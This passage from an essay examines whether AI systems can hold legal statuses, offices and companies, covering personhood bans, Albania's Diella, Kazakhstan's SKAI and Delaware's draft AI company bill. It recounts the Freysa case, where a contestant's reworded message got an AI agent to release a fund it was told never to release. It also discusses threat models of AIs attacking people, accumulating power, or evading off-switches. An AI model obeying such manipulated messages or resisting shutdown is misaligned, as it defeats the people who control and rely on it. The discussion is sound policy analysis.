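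One of List's referees objected that a company may respond to reasons only because the people in it do. An AI system has no human members whose judgement it could rely on. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity, so a machine might respond to reasons without human members. That is possible, but whether a particular system does so is an empirical question. We would want to know whether an AI registrar reversed a refusal when an applicant gave it a good reason, upheld the refusal when the reason was bad, and behaved the same way when nobody was checking.

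The comparison with companies can also be used to argue against AI systems holding a status. List notes that Hakli and Mäkelä, two of the philosophers who defended Searle's account of acceptance, deny that robots or group agents can be morally responsible. People who share their view can still let companies hold offices for practical reasons, but then they can't exclude AI systems merely for not being moral agents.

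### Answering for decisions

An official is answerable if others can demand her reasons and act when those reasons are bad. List describes a case in which nobody fully answered for an organisation's conduct, the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company had been careless at every level, but the law did not treat the company itself as responsible, and no individual's share of the blame seemed to match the harm. AI could produce similar gaps in responsibility, because a system may do damage even if its designers, owners and operators have all been careful.

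An AI system does not become responsible for harm just because we can't find anyone else to blame. List points out that the same is true of a hurricane. In his view, anyone we hold responsible for a choice must have moral agency, access to the information needed to judge that choice, and control over it. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems meet these conditions or their legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Assets or insurance could back up either arrangement.

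In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, often to solve a practical problem. They start there rather than with the question of what an AI must be like before a community can hold it responsible. The holder needs an "address", a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither arrangement assumes that the ship or the river is conscious.

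Leibo and colleagues argue that communities can give an AI only some of the rights and duties that make up personhood, such as the right to make contracts but not the right to vote. Their main concern is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or software, much as courts can seize a ship under maritime law.

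These examples show that people can attach rights and liabilities to almost anything. But a ship makes no decisions and a river needs people to speak for it, so both are closer to the banknote than to the registrar. In a more relevant hypothetical case from Leibo and colleagues, a woman trains an AI on her writings and messages, and her will appoints it to divide her estate and settle disputes among her heirs. They say the AI's fitness for this role depends on whether it is faithful to her values, consistent, competent and hard to manipulate, and that none of these qualities depends on consciousness. They also see reason to have a person sign off on the result and take responsibility for it.

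That case is strong because penalties work differently on software. A dishonest human executor can lose her money or liberty and can't easily become someone else, whereas an AI might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues suggest registering each agent under a lasting identity, with money that it forfeits if it misbehaves. They compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner let a slave trade with and that limited the owner's liability. They also describe letting an agent operate only within a network of supervisors and colleagues, who share the penalty if they fail to restrain it.

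If the prospect of losing money changes an AI's behavior, the penalty can deter it as it would a person. If not, seizing the money still compensates the victim, and shutting the system down still stops the harm. But the court would then be treating the AI like a ship it can seize, and nobody would answer for the decision.

Consciousness matters more when we ask what people owe an AI for its own sake. List separates rights that protect someone for their own sake from "derivative" rights, which exist because they are useful to others. A university, for example, may own buildings because this helps it to teach. List thinks that only something conscious, or potentially conscious, can have the first kind of right, but that derivative rights and responsibility do not require consciousness. The powers of an office are mostly derivative. A judge can send people to prison because this is supposed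 to serve the public. On List's view, then, an AI would not have to be conscious to have such powers.

Leibo and colleagues add that people apply the test of consciousness unevenly. The possibility that something is conscious is enough to start a debate about its rights, but people demand impossible proof of an inner state before giving it responsibilities. A community could still insist that only a conscious being may judge or govern. This would keep an AI out of office even if the community was wrong about which beings are conscious.

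### AI systems among those who accept

If AI agents replaced the bank clerk and the depot manager in the van sale, the sale would go through only if the agents treated the official's signature as valid.

Searle would deny that the agents accept anything, because he holds that collective acceptance requires minds that can have attitudes. He could attribute the acceptance to the people who installed the agents and told them which signatures to honour. On an equilibrium account, it is enough that the agents act in a certain way and that others expect them to, though the practical result is much the same because the van leaves the depot on either account.

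AI officials can have a large effect on a contested claim to office when everyone knows whether they will obey. Suppose that 40 of the other 99 officials in the obedience game are AI systems, and everyone knows they will obey the claimant. A human official still wants at least 60 of the others to obey, but now only 20 of the 59 other humans need to. If each is 40% likely to obey, the chance of this is about 86%, which is above the threshold of 75%, so she obeys too. With 99 human colleagues equally likely to obey, the chance of reaching 60 would have been practically zero. If everyone knows instead that the 40 systems will refuse, the claimant can't succeed, because at most 59 others could obey and each human official wants at least 60.

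If the systems are predictable, human officials respond to them as they would to colleagues who had made up their minds, whether or not the systems have an opinion about who has a right to the office. An AI can therefore help to sustain or block a status even if Searle is right that it accepts nothing. Whoever decides how the systems behave has a corresponding influence over who holds office.

An AI could also change what people accept. Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, propose testing this with a parlour game. Players look for words that begin with a given letter and fit categories such as foods or places, then argue about doubtful answers and settle them by majority vote. At least one player is a machine, and everyone knows it. To win, it has to persuade the others that its more inventive words belong in the category, which is a small-scale version of getting people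 to agree that X counts as Y. Kennedy and Phillips think a machine could have this influence without understanding things as people do. If a machine persuaded a population to recognise a new office, the people's acceptance would still be what created the office.

### A convention among language models

AI systems can also reach agreement among themselves. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes experiments in which populations of agents from a single language model played a naming game. In each step, the program picked two agents at random and each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained points, and if not, both lost the same number. The standard version had 24 agents and 10 letters, and each agent could see only its own last five interactions.

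Nothing rewarded the agents for agreeing as a whole population, and the instructions didn't tell them that they belonged to one. But with every model tested, the agents eventually settled on a single letter. Agents running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, while those running the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed, and agents choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

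Some letters won more often than others, and not always because individual agents preferred them. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move, but their populations still favoured particular ones. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the effect in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. An agent nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. But after certain pairs of failures, the agents treated the letters differently. They chose M about 85% of the time after one such history, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. Such asymmetries accumulated as the agents interacted, so testing a single agent before it joined a group would not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

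The researchers then tried to overturn a convention. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with one letter, and added a committed minority that always played the other. When the minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to its letter. A smaller minority left the population divided, because its members never switched. The size needed depended on the model and the letter, and a favoured letter was harder to displace. The researchers cite comparable experiments with people, in which the threshold was about 25%.

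Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data. They also thought the result trivial, because agents that keep using a successful letter would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this strategy works for two players but could prevent a population from agreeing, since different pairs would get stuck on different letters. When they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every model said one player, in all five repetitions. Some Llama 3.1 populations also abandoned an established letter for a favoured one without any committed minority, which they would not have done if they had been carrying out a known solution.

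The reply is a good answer to the idea that the models were following a script. But it doesn't show that the agents started without relevant knowledge, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model may know from its training that repeating a success is sensible. People also bring such knowledge to a new group, and the experiment is still good evidence that language models can create a shared convention without a leader or a common plan. The models it tested are well behind those of 2026.

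### From a convention to a power

Once all the agents use M, an agent that plays Q loses points but wrongs no one, because it has no obligation to the others to play M. No agent can change the letter by announcing a new one. The committed minority had to keep playing its letter until the others switched, while an official with power over the letter could have changed it with one announcement.

Suppose one agent, the caller, announces a letter each morning, and the others play that letter even if a different one worked the day before. They ignore announcements by anyone else, refuse to deal with agents that disobey, and have a procedure for replacing the caller. The caller's position looks much like an office, because whoever holds it can change what the others have to do. Hindriks and Guala could regard this as an institution, since language models, unlike butterflies, can state their rules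 and adopt different ones. Searle would say that the agents only behave as if the caller had a power, because none of them can recognise a duty to obey.

Even if Hindriks and Guala are right, the caller has no power over people. Like the land customs of Mer before 1992, the agents' rules would give nobody an enforceable claim against outsiders. Agents could pay one another in their own tokens, but a landlord would not have to accept the tokens as rent.

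People could extend the caller's power to cover themselves. If a haulage firm agreed to run its lorries on whatever schedule the caller announced, and its drivers and customers went along with this, the caller could change what the drivers had to do. The announcements would have force because the firm accepted them, and the firm could withdraw its acceptance.

People may also adapt to the agents without accepting any such power. If most of a supplier's customers buy through AI agents that ignore invoices in the old format, the supplier will probably change the format to keep its customers, not because it owes the agents anything. The agents' influence, like that of the lender with most of a town's mortgages, is not a status.

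## What an AI can hold in its own name today

Agents in the naming game can agree on conventions among themselves, but that agreement gives them no claim against an outsider such as a landlord. To have such a claim, an AI system needs acceptance from the courts, banks and registries that decide who holds what. As of December 2026, it has very little. An AI can move money, and its output can affect real decisions, but these institutions look to a human or a company to own the money or answer for the decision.

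### Personhood

American law treats AI systems as objects. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) notes that it isn't settled whether they are products, services or something else. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) reports that no court had yet granted an AI personhood.

In the best-known attempt to get an AI a legal status, Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed patent applications that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023, and it rejected his fallback argument that he was entitled to the inventions because he owned the machine. South Africa's patent office had registered one of the patents in 2021, but it doesn't examine the merits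 of applications.

Four American states have gone further and banned AI personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Under its law, which Blomquist and Long reprint in *Idaho Legislation*, AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The law exempts cities, companies and other entities that Idaho recognised as legal persons before July 2022.

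North Dakota changed its general definition of "person" to exclude artificial intelligence. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the word covers individuals, organisations and government bodies. The governor signed the bill on 11 April 2023, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023).

Utah's law, which took effect on 1 May 2024, is the most thorough. Under the Utah Code section *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to an AI or recognise it in one. The same ban covers weather, plants and astronomical objects, among other things. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so the ban rules out the status of a company as well as that of a human being. "Governmental entity" includes the courts and the Legislature, as Counsel Stack's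 *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) shows. The Legislature can repeal its own statute, so in practice the ban mostly binds judges and local governments.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. The first version of its bill also defined "life" and "natural person", but Legilist's *SB 837* records that the Senate replaced these definitions with one sentence. The enacted law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

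These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. As AI Frontiers points out, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person. Legislators have some reason to worry that judges might do so. Common law develops by analogy, and Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks a lawyer could build a plausible case for AI personhood on existing decisions about corporate rights.

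The sponsors gave broader reasons. Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. Tennessee's sponsors cited the prospect of robot chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Kalantry objects that lawmakers in Idaho and Utah treat human genetics as the test of personhood, a test that can't explain why both states also treat companies as persons. She also opposes AI personhood, but because she thinks it would harm people.

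Published counts of these laws differ because some include bills that have not passed. AI Frontiers counted bills in 12 states between 2022 and September 2026, but only four of those states had enacted a ban. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, counted nine states that had introduced or enacted such laws, and listed Tennessee's as pending after it had passed.

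Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill had not become law by September. The Ohio and Missouri bills, which would declare that AI systems are not sentient, had not become law by then either. Rost also lists bills in South Carolina and Washington. A Kentucky legislator announced another in September, and James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

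The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, is challenging Utah's ban in court because the ban covers animals as well as AI. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. According to Rost, part of the argument is that the Legislature has intruded on the powers of the courts. The case was still pending when Rost wrote in mid-2026.

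### Money and property

Only legal persons can own things, so an AI has no title to money or property, even in states without a ban. A Missouri House of Representatives bill, *HB 1746*, would make this explicit by barring an AI from owning or holding title to land, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets. Any assets associated with an AI would belong to a responsible human being or organisation.

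A bank account can't exist without an accepted holder, because the balance is a debt that the bank owes to somebody. American banking rules define a customer as a person who opens an account, and the bank has to collect a name, an address and an identification number. Under the same rules, if a member opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a small civic club, the customer is the member. An AI is in much the same position as the club. Someone could open an account for it and let it make all the payments, but the bank would owe the balance to that person and would take that person's instructions to close the account.

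An AI agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone accepting it as the holder. A wallet has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a public address calculated from the key. To send coins, a program uses the key to sign a transaction, and the computers that run the network check the signature by arithmetic, without checking who or what made it. An AI agent can generate a key in a fraction of a second, and if it has the only copy, nobody else can move the coins. The coins would still be worth nothing if people didn't accept them as payment.

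In a November 2024 experiment, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it this kind of control over a cryptocurrency prize fund and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the fund. After 481 messages had failed to get the money released, a contestant told Freysa that its command for approving transfers was meant for incoming payments, and then offered to contribute $100. Freysa ran the command, which sent the contestant the whole fund, worth about $47,000.

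Freysa's decision moved the money as effectively as an owner's signature would have, but Freysa never owned it. If a thief had hacked the wallet, the developers or the contestants might have gone to court to recover the money, but Freysa could not have.

An agent can also control coins that legally belong to someone else. Suppose that the owner of a trading agent dies, and the agent has the only copy of the key to the owner's coins. The coins now belong to the owner's heirs, but only the agent can move them. The agent is like the thief who drove the van out of the depot, except that it may have done nothing wrong. A court could order anyone who runs the agent's servers to hand over the key or switch the agent off. If the court couldn't find such a person, the heirs' title would be worth little in practice.

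A key gives less control over coins that have an issuer. The company Tether issues USDT, a token that it promises to redeem for a dollar. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million of USDT in wallets that investigators had linked to a trafficking and fraud ring in Southeast Asia. The holders managed these wallets themselves and could still sign valid transfers with their keys, but the program that records who has USDT rejected the transfers. An AI that kept its savings in such tokens would depend on the issuer being willing to keep dealing with it, much as a depositor depends on a bank.

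Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. However, an AI that wants to turn bitcoin into dollars will usually need an exchange, and regulated exchanges have to identify their customers as banks do. The AI can avoid exchanges by paying people who accept bitcoin directly and don't care who is paying. But if a supplier takes the coins and delivers nothing, the AI has no contract it can enforce.

### Offices

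Rules for public office usually require the holder to be human, often implicitly, by requiring a citizen or an adult. Two governments have nonetheless announced that an AI holds a senior position.

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, started in 2025 as an assistant on a government website. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for Information Society built it with Microsoft and OpenAI technology before the government raised it to ministerial rank. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the contracts the state awards to private firms, and presented it as a remedy for corruption.

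Many members of parliament objected that a minister must be a citizen and a human being, according to *Albanië, van harte! Premier*, a post on the Dutch blog GeenStijl. Albania's constitution supports their objection, because only someone eligible for election to parliament can become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. The president's decree avoided the problem by making Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the position's powers belong to a human office-holder.

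Legally, Diella is more like the traffic light than the registrar. It can sort bids or recommend a winner, but an award binds the state only if an official with authority over the contract adopts and signs it. A losing bidder has to bring any complaint against that official's institution.

A year later Rama was still promoting the project. In a speech to the United Nations on 25 September 2026, covered in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he called Diella an "instrument", which fairly describes its legal position. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed it was by then under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders.

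Kazakhstan's case is closer to a real appointment. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the state holding company for much of the country's oil, uranium, rail and power industries, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. Samruk-Kazyna managed about $88 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*.

Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, however, only a natural person can be a director. If a court applied that rule, SKAI's vote would count only as advice, whatever the fund called it. The rule makes no practical difference as long as the human directors agree, because the resolution would pass without SKAI's vote and the human chair and secretary sign the minutes. It would matter if SKAI cast the deciding vote on a large sale and someone harmed by the sale asked a court to cancel the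 resolution. A human director who harms the company may also have to pay damages, but SKAI has no assets to pay them with.

On 11 November 2026, anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reported the appointment of his successor on 1 December and the president's call for major reform. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) describes plans for an overhaul. It is unclear whether SKAI will keep its board seat. The government is the fund's only shareholder and can change the board as it sees fit.

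A professional licence is another status that an AI might plausibly seek in most American states, since it may already be able to do some of the work. But a Delaware law effective from 23 April 2026 bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a physician, physician assistant or nurse, or from using those titles, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule applies regardless of skill, so an AI that outperformed every doctor in Delaware at diagnosis would still need a licensed person to take responsibility for the patient.

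Missouri's bill would apply the same approach to business, voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. The four enacted bans contain no provision this specific.

### Whether to ban AI personhood

Many supporters and opponents of the bans agree that current AI systems should not be legal persons. They disagree about whether to rule out personhood for later systems, and the answer depends partly on which kind they mean. A natural person, such as a human being, has rights that the state recognises but did not create, while a juristic person, such as a company, has whatever rights the state finds it useful to give.

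Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both for AI. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified, lasting consciousness that can feel good or bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness these networks do have is the wrong kind, partly because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms and it is hard to say which part would be the person.

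Rost objects that the bans will stay fixed while the systems and the science change. He does not claim that AI systems are conscious, but he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He would accept a ban that expired after ten years unless the legislature renewed it, or one that lawmakers had to review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

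Rost argues that the AI bans can have lasting effects even though legislatures can repeal them at any time, because institutions treat such laws as a signal. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but its funding fell by 96 percent and took 24 years to recover. Rost acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the AI bans don't affect research funding.

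Hoel and Aguirre instead recommend reducing the risk of wronging a conscious machine by building "qualiaphobic" AI, networks designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If that worked, a ban would wrong nobody. But designers would need to know which features of a network produce consciousness, and scientists don't agree on that.

The case for juristic personhood doesn't depend on consciousness. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the possibility that companies will build AI systems that match human abilities but have goals people don't share. They argue that existing law makes violent conflict with such systems more likely. People can legally switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, and the AI can't own anything or enforce an agreement, so it has little to gain from leaving people in power. Knowing this, people have a reason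 to act against it first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. Each side chooses whether to keep the peace or attack, and the table gives the payoff to each.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 2 | 0 |
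| Keep the peace, with trade | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both would have got 2 by keeping the peace. If the AI can make enforceable contracts, mutual peace also brings gains from trade and is worth 4 to each side. A side that expects peace then does best by keeping it. Mutual attack is still stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If p is the chance that the other side will keep the peace, keeping the peace is worth 4p and attacking is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so peace is the better choice only if p is greater than 1/2. As in the obedience game, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, and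 legal rights help only if the AI believes that people will honour them.

Hoel and Aguirre's best reply is that rights would change the balance of power. Hoel's own summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), describes rights as freedom from control. AI systems that could own property could also argue for further rights, and they are easier to sympathise with than companies. If they ever got the vote, their owners could make enough copies to outvote everyone else. Trade makes an AI richer, and a richer AI may gain more by attacking. If the payoff from a successful attack in the table rises from 3 to 5, peace is no longer stable even with trade. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore works only while trading with people is worth more to an AI than taking what they have.

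Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, respond to the worry about control. A state can dissolve a corporate person it created, so an AI with that status would come with a legal off-switch. They argue that even an AI with the rights of a natural person could be suspended, as long as someone preserved its software and memory. American law already allows quarantine and detention before trial, which restrict a person's liberty to protect others. They add that a system that cooperates because it has rights is easier to switch off than one that is resisting.

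This answers the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal. It does much less to answer Hoel and Aguirre, who worry that AI systems with money and lawyers would gain enough influence to stop anyone from using the switch. But withholding rights may not prevent this either. AI Frontiers grants that legal rights could help a rogue AI accumulate wealth and power, but notes that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them.

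Liability is a more immediate issue. AI Frontiers suggests that personhood could help close the kind of responsibility gap that List described, because an agent with its own assets could pay damages. Kalantry fears that victims could then sue only the AI and not the developer, which has far more money. Compulsory insurance would help only if it was large enough to cover the damage. She prefers a model closer to a California law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

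*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) gives a reason to take Kalantry's fear seriously. When a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, the company argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product-liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. A federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument in May 2025. The company could make these arguments without claiming that the chatbot was a person, but it would have had another defence if the chatbot had held rights and debts of its own. A legislature could block that defence by keeping developers liable alongside the AI, which would also preserve most of the benefit that AI Frontiers hopes for.

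Narrower bans would answer several objections on both sides. AI Frontiers suggests prohibiting particular rights, such as voting, marriage or access to bank accounts and the stock market. This fits Leibo and colleagues' view that personhood is a bundle whose parts can be granted separately. Hoel and Aguirre would reply that almost any right gives an AI a means of obtaining the next one. They have a point about timing, because a right is easier to refuse than to take back from holders who can pay for a campaign to keep it.

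A ban on personhood also leaves open the possibility of an AI running a company, which worries Hoel more than direct recognition. Companies already have many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on influencing elections, and an AI that ran one could use them all. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company would openly allow an AI to be in charge. Idaho's ban protects the legal personhood of companies, and according to AI Frontiers, none of the enacted laws settles whether something that isn't a person may run one.

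## Companies run by an AI

When an AI runs a company, the company is the legal person and the AI only decides what the company does. An AI that can't own property could therefore still control property that the company owns. Banks, courts and registries have dealt with companies as owners for centuries, so they would only have to accept a new kind of manager.

### A status with no body

A company suits this purpose because its status doesn't attach to anything physical. Smith (2008), in *Searle and de Soto*, calls this a "freestanding Y term", meaning a Y in Searle's formula "X counts as Y" that has no X. In one of his examples, Jane takes two seconds to give Joan a watch, and Joan then owns it for years. Joan's ownership depends on her and the watch but isn't part of either. Similarly, a company created by filing a form can outlast both the form and the person who filed it.

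Smith adds that records maintain these statuses. A title deed represents ownership, much as a written list of moves represents a game of blindfold chess. It doesn't count as ownership in the way that a piece of paper counts as a banknote. Searle largely accepted this. He said that a company splits its stock by changing an entry in its records, without physically splitting anything, and each shareholder then has twice as many shares.

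But a status can't do things like sign a lease, so a company also needs rules about whose acts count as its own. For example, a vote of the directors counts as the company's decision. Unlike a president, who both holds and uses the powers of the office, a company can use its powers only through someone or something that acts for it. Legislators could therefore let an AI use most of a company's powers by changing the rule about who acts for the company, without letting the AI own anything.

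At present, the law usually requires people to run a company. For example, the directors of a Delaware corporation must be human beings. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement, and they can appoint another company to manage it. But the manager still has to be a legal person of some kind, which software is not.

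### Bayern's company without members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to put a program in control of a company. Someone forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain program determines. She then resigns as the only member, and nobody replaces her. If the company survives, it can own property and make contracts without any human in charge of it.

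Bayern argues that an agreement can give legal effect to an outside process, such as a program's output, just as a loan agreement does when its interest rate follows a published index. The program never becomes a manager or a legal person. Bayern concludes that, for practical purposes, software can already act through a company without a new law giving it rights.

The argument depends on the company surviving the resignation. A model statute that several American states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because the statute lists the rules an agreement may not change and this one isn't among them. Delaware's LLC statute is less favourable to his argument, since it dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless a new member joins in time.

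Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2023 essay in *Science*. They argued that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without any human in charge, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

Even if Bayern is right about the text of the statute, a judge doesn't have to uphold the arrangement and has good reasons to refuse. An operating agreement is supposed to be among a company's members, so it is odd for one to govern a company with none. If the program broke the agreement, no member would remain to object. The legislators who allowed single-member LLCs were also probably thinking of small businesses, not ownerless ones. Courts have had little occasion to decide the question. Until they do, a landlord who rents to a memberless company risks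 a ruling that the company no longer exists, and the company may lack the acceptance it needs.

Legislatures that have passed laws for software-run organisations have been more cautious. A decentralized autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes and carries out its decisions through programs on a blockchain. Wyoming has let DAOs form as LLCs since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a law recognising them in 2022. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that legally recognised DAOs still require human input and registration.

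### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware is considering a more direct approach that would make an AI agent the legal manager of a company. The state matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from companies supply about a third of the state's revenue. Officials hope a new kind of company would bring in more.

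A state committee produced the draft in June 2026 after studying business uses of AI for a year. One part, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), sets up a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which approved applicants can test AI-run businesses under supervision and with exemptions from some state rules. The other part creates the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

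Section 81-102 defines the manager of an AIC as the AI agent that the member has designated to manage the AIC's affairs and conduct its business. An AI agent is software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The section counts an AI agent as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager. An AI agent can't be the member, who must be a human being or one of four kinds of Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC.

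Under section 81-204, the AIC can sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever is necessary or convenient for its activities. Those activities must stay within a statement of purpose the member files with the state, and they can't include banking. Section 81-301 puts the manager in charge of the business and makes it the AIC's agent, so contracts it signs within its authority bind the AIC. The manager must document each action in a signed record. The operating agreement can't change any of this, so a member can't use it to reserve management for itself.

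The agent would have institutional power, since it could change what people must do. If it signed a lease, the landlord would have to hand over the premises and the AIC would have to pay the rent, even if no human had read the lease. Albania's Diella has no such power, because an official has to adopt its recommendations before they bind anyone.

Section 81-103 presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human being could reasonably foresee. A court would not need to settle whether Searle was right about computers, because the law would treat the agent's conduct as intentional.

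The presumption of knowledge could be very broad. Suppose an AIC sells a paint containing a solvent that an obscure toxicology paper found to be harmful. If the agent's training data included the paper, or the agent could have worked out the danger from basic chemistry, the AIC would struggle to claim ignorance. By contrast, someone suing an ordinary company might have to find an employee who knew about the danger.

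Under section 81-303, the AIC alone owes its debts, and a creditor can't pursue the member merely for being the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, the member also isn't liable on the ground that the AIC was only the member's instrument. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by allowing business that it knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose. A violation can be willful even if the violator didn't know that the law prohibited the conduct but should have.

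### Who holds which power

Section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to start and maintain an action in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If a customer refused to pay, the agent could send reminders and prepare the papers, but the member would have to decide whether to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's Secretary of State, write that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", which conflicts with the draft on suits that the AIC brings. The agent could presumably direct the defence when someone sued the AIC, as part of managing the business.

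The agent would therefore have to rely on customers paying voluntarily unless the member was willing to sue. The commentary may describe what its authors intend, and the legislature could still amend the section to match that intent.

The member also has extensive control over the agent. The draft has no clause on dismissing a manager, but the member chooses the agent and may change its structure, abilities and training. If the AIC has no manager, the member must run the business and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. The member can dissolve the company at any time. The agent has no right to keep its position or to object to being retrained.

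| Power | AI agent | Member | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the business and sign contracts | Yes | Only while there is no manager | No |
| Pay out profits to the member | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sue to enforce the AIC's rights | No | Yes | No |
| Change the statement of purpose | No | Yes | No |
| Choose or retrain the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Dissolve the AIC | No | Yes | Yes |

The state can dissolve an AIC in two ways. Under section 81-601, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. Grounds include too little capital, unlawful activities and going 30 days without an agent. The sandbox administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she chooses, can also order dissolution without going to court, for example because an AIC is harmful to Delaware's residents. The member can appeal that order to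 the committee that oversees the sandbox, but not to a judge.

But dissolution, the off-switch in Alexander and Simon's argument, ends only the company's legal status. The software can keep running, and if it has the only key to the company's cryptocurrency, it can keep spending the money. The draft partly addresses this by requiring each applicant to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. The application must also describe emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity, but the draft doesn't require anyone to test those measures.

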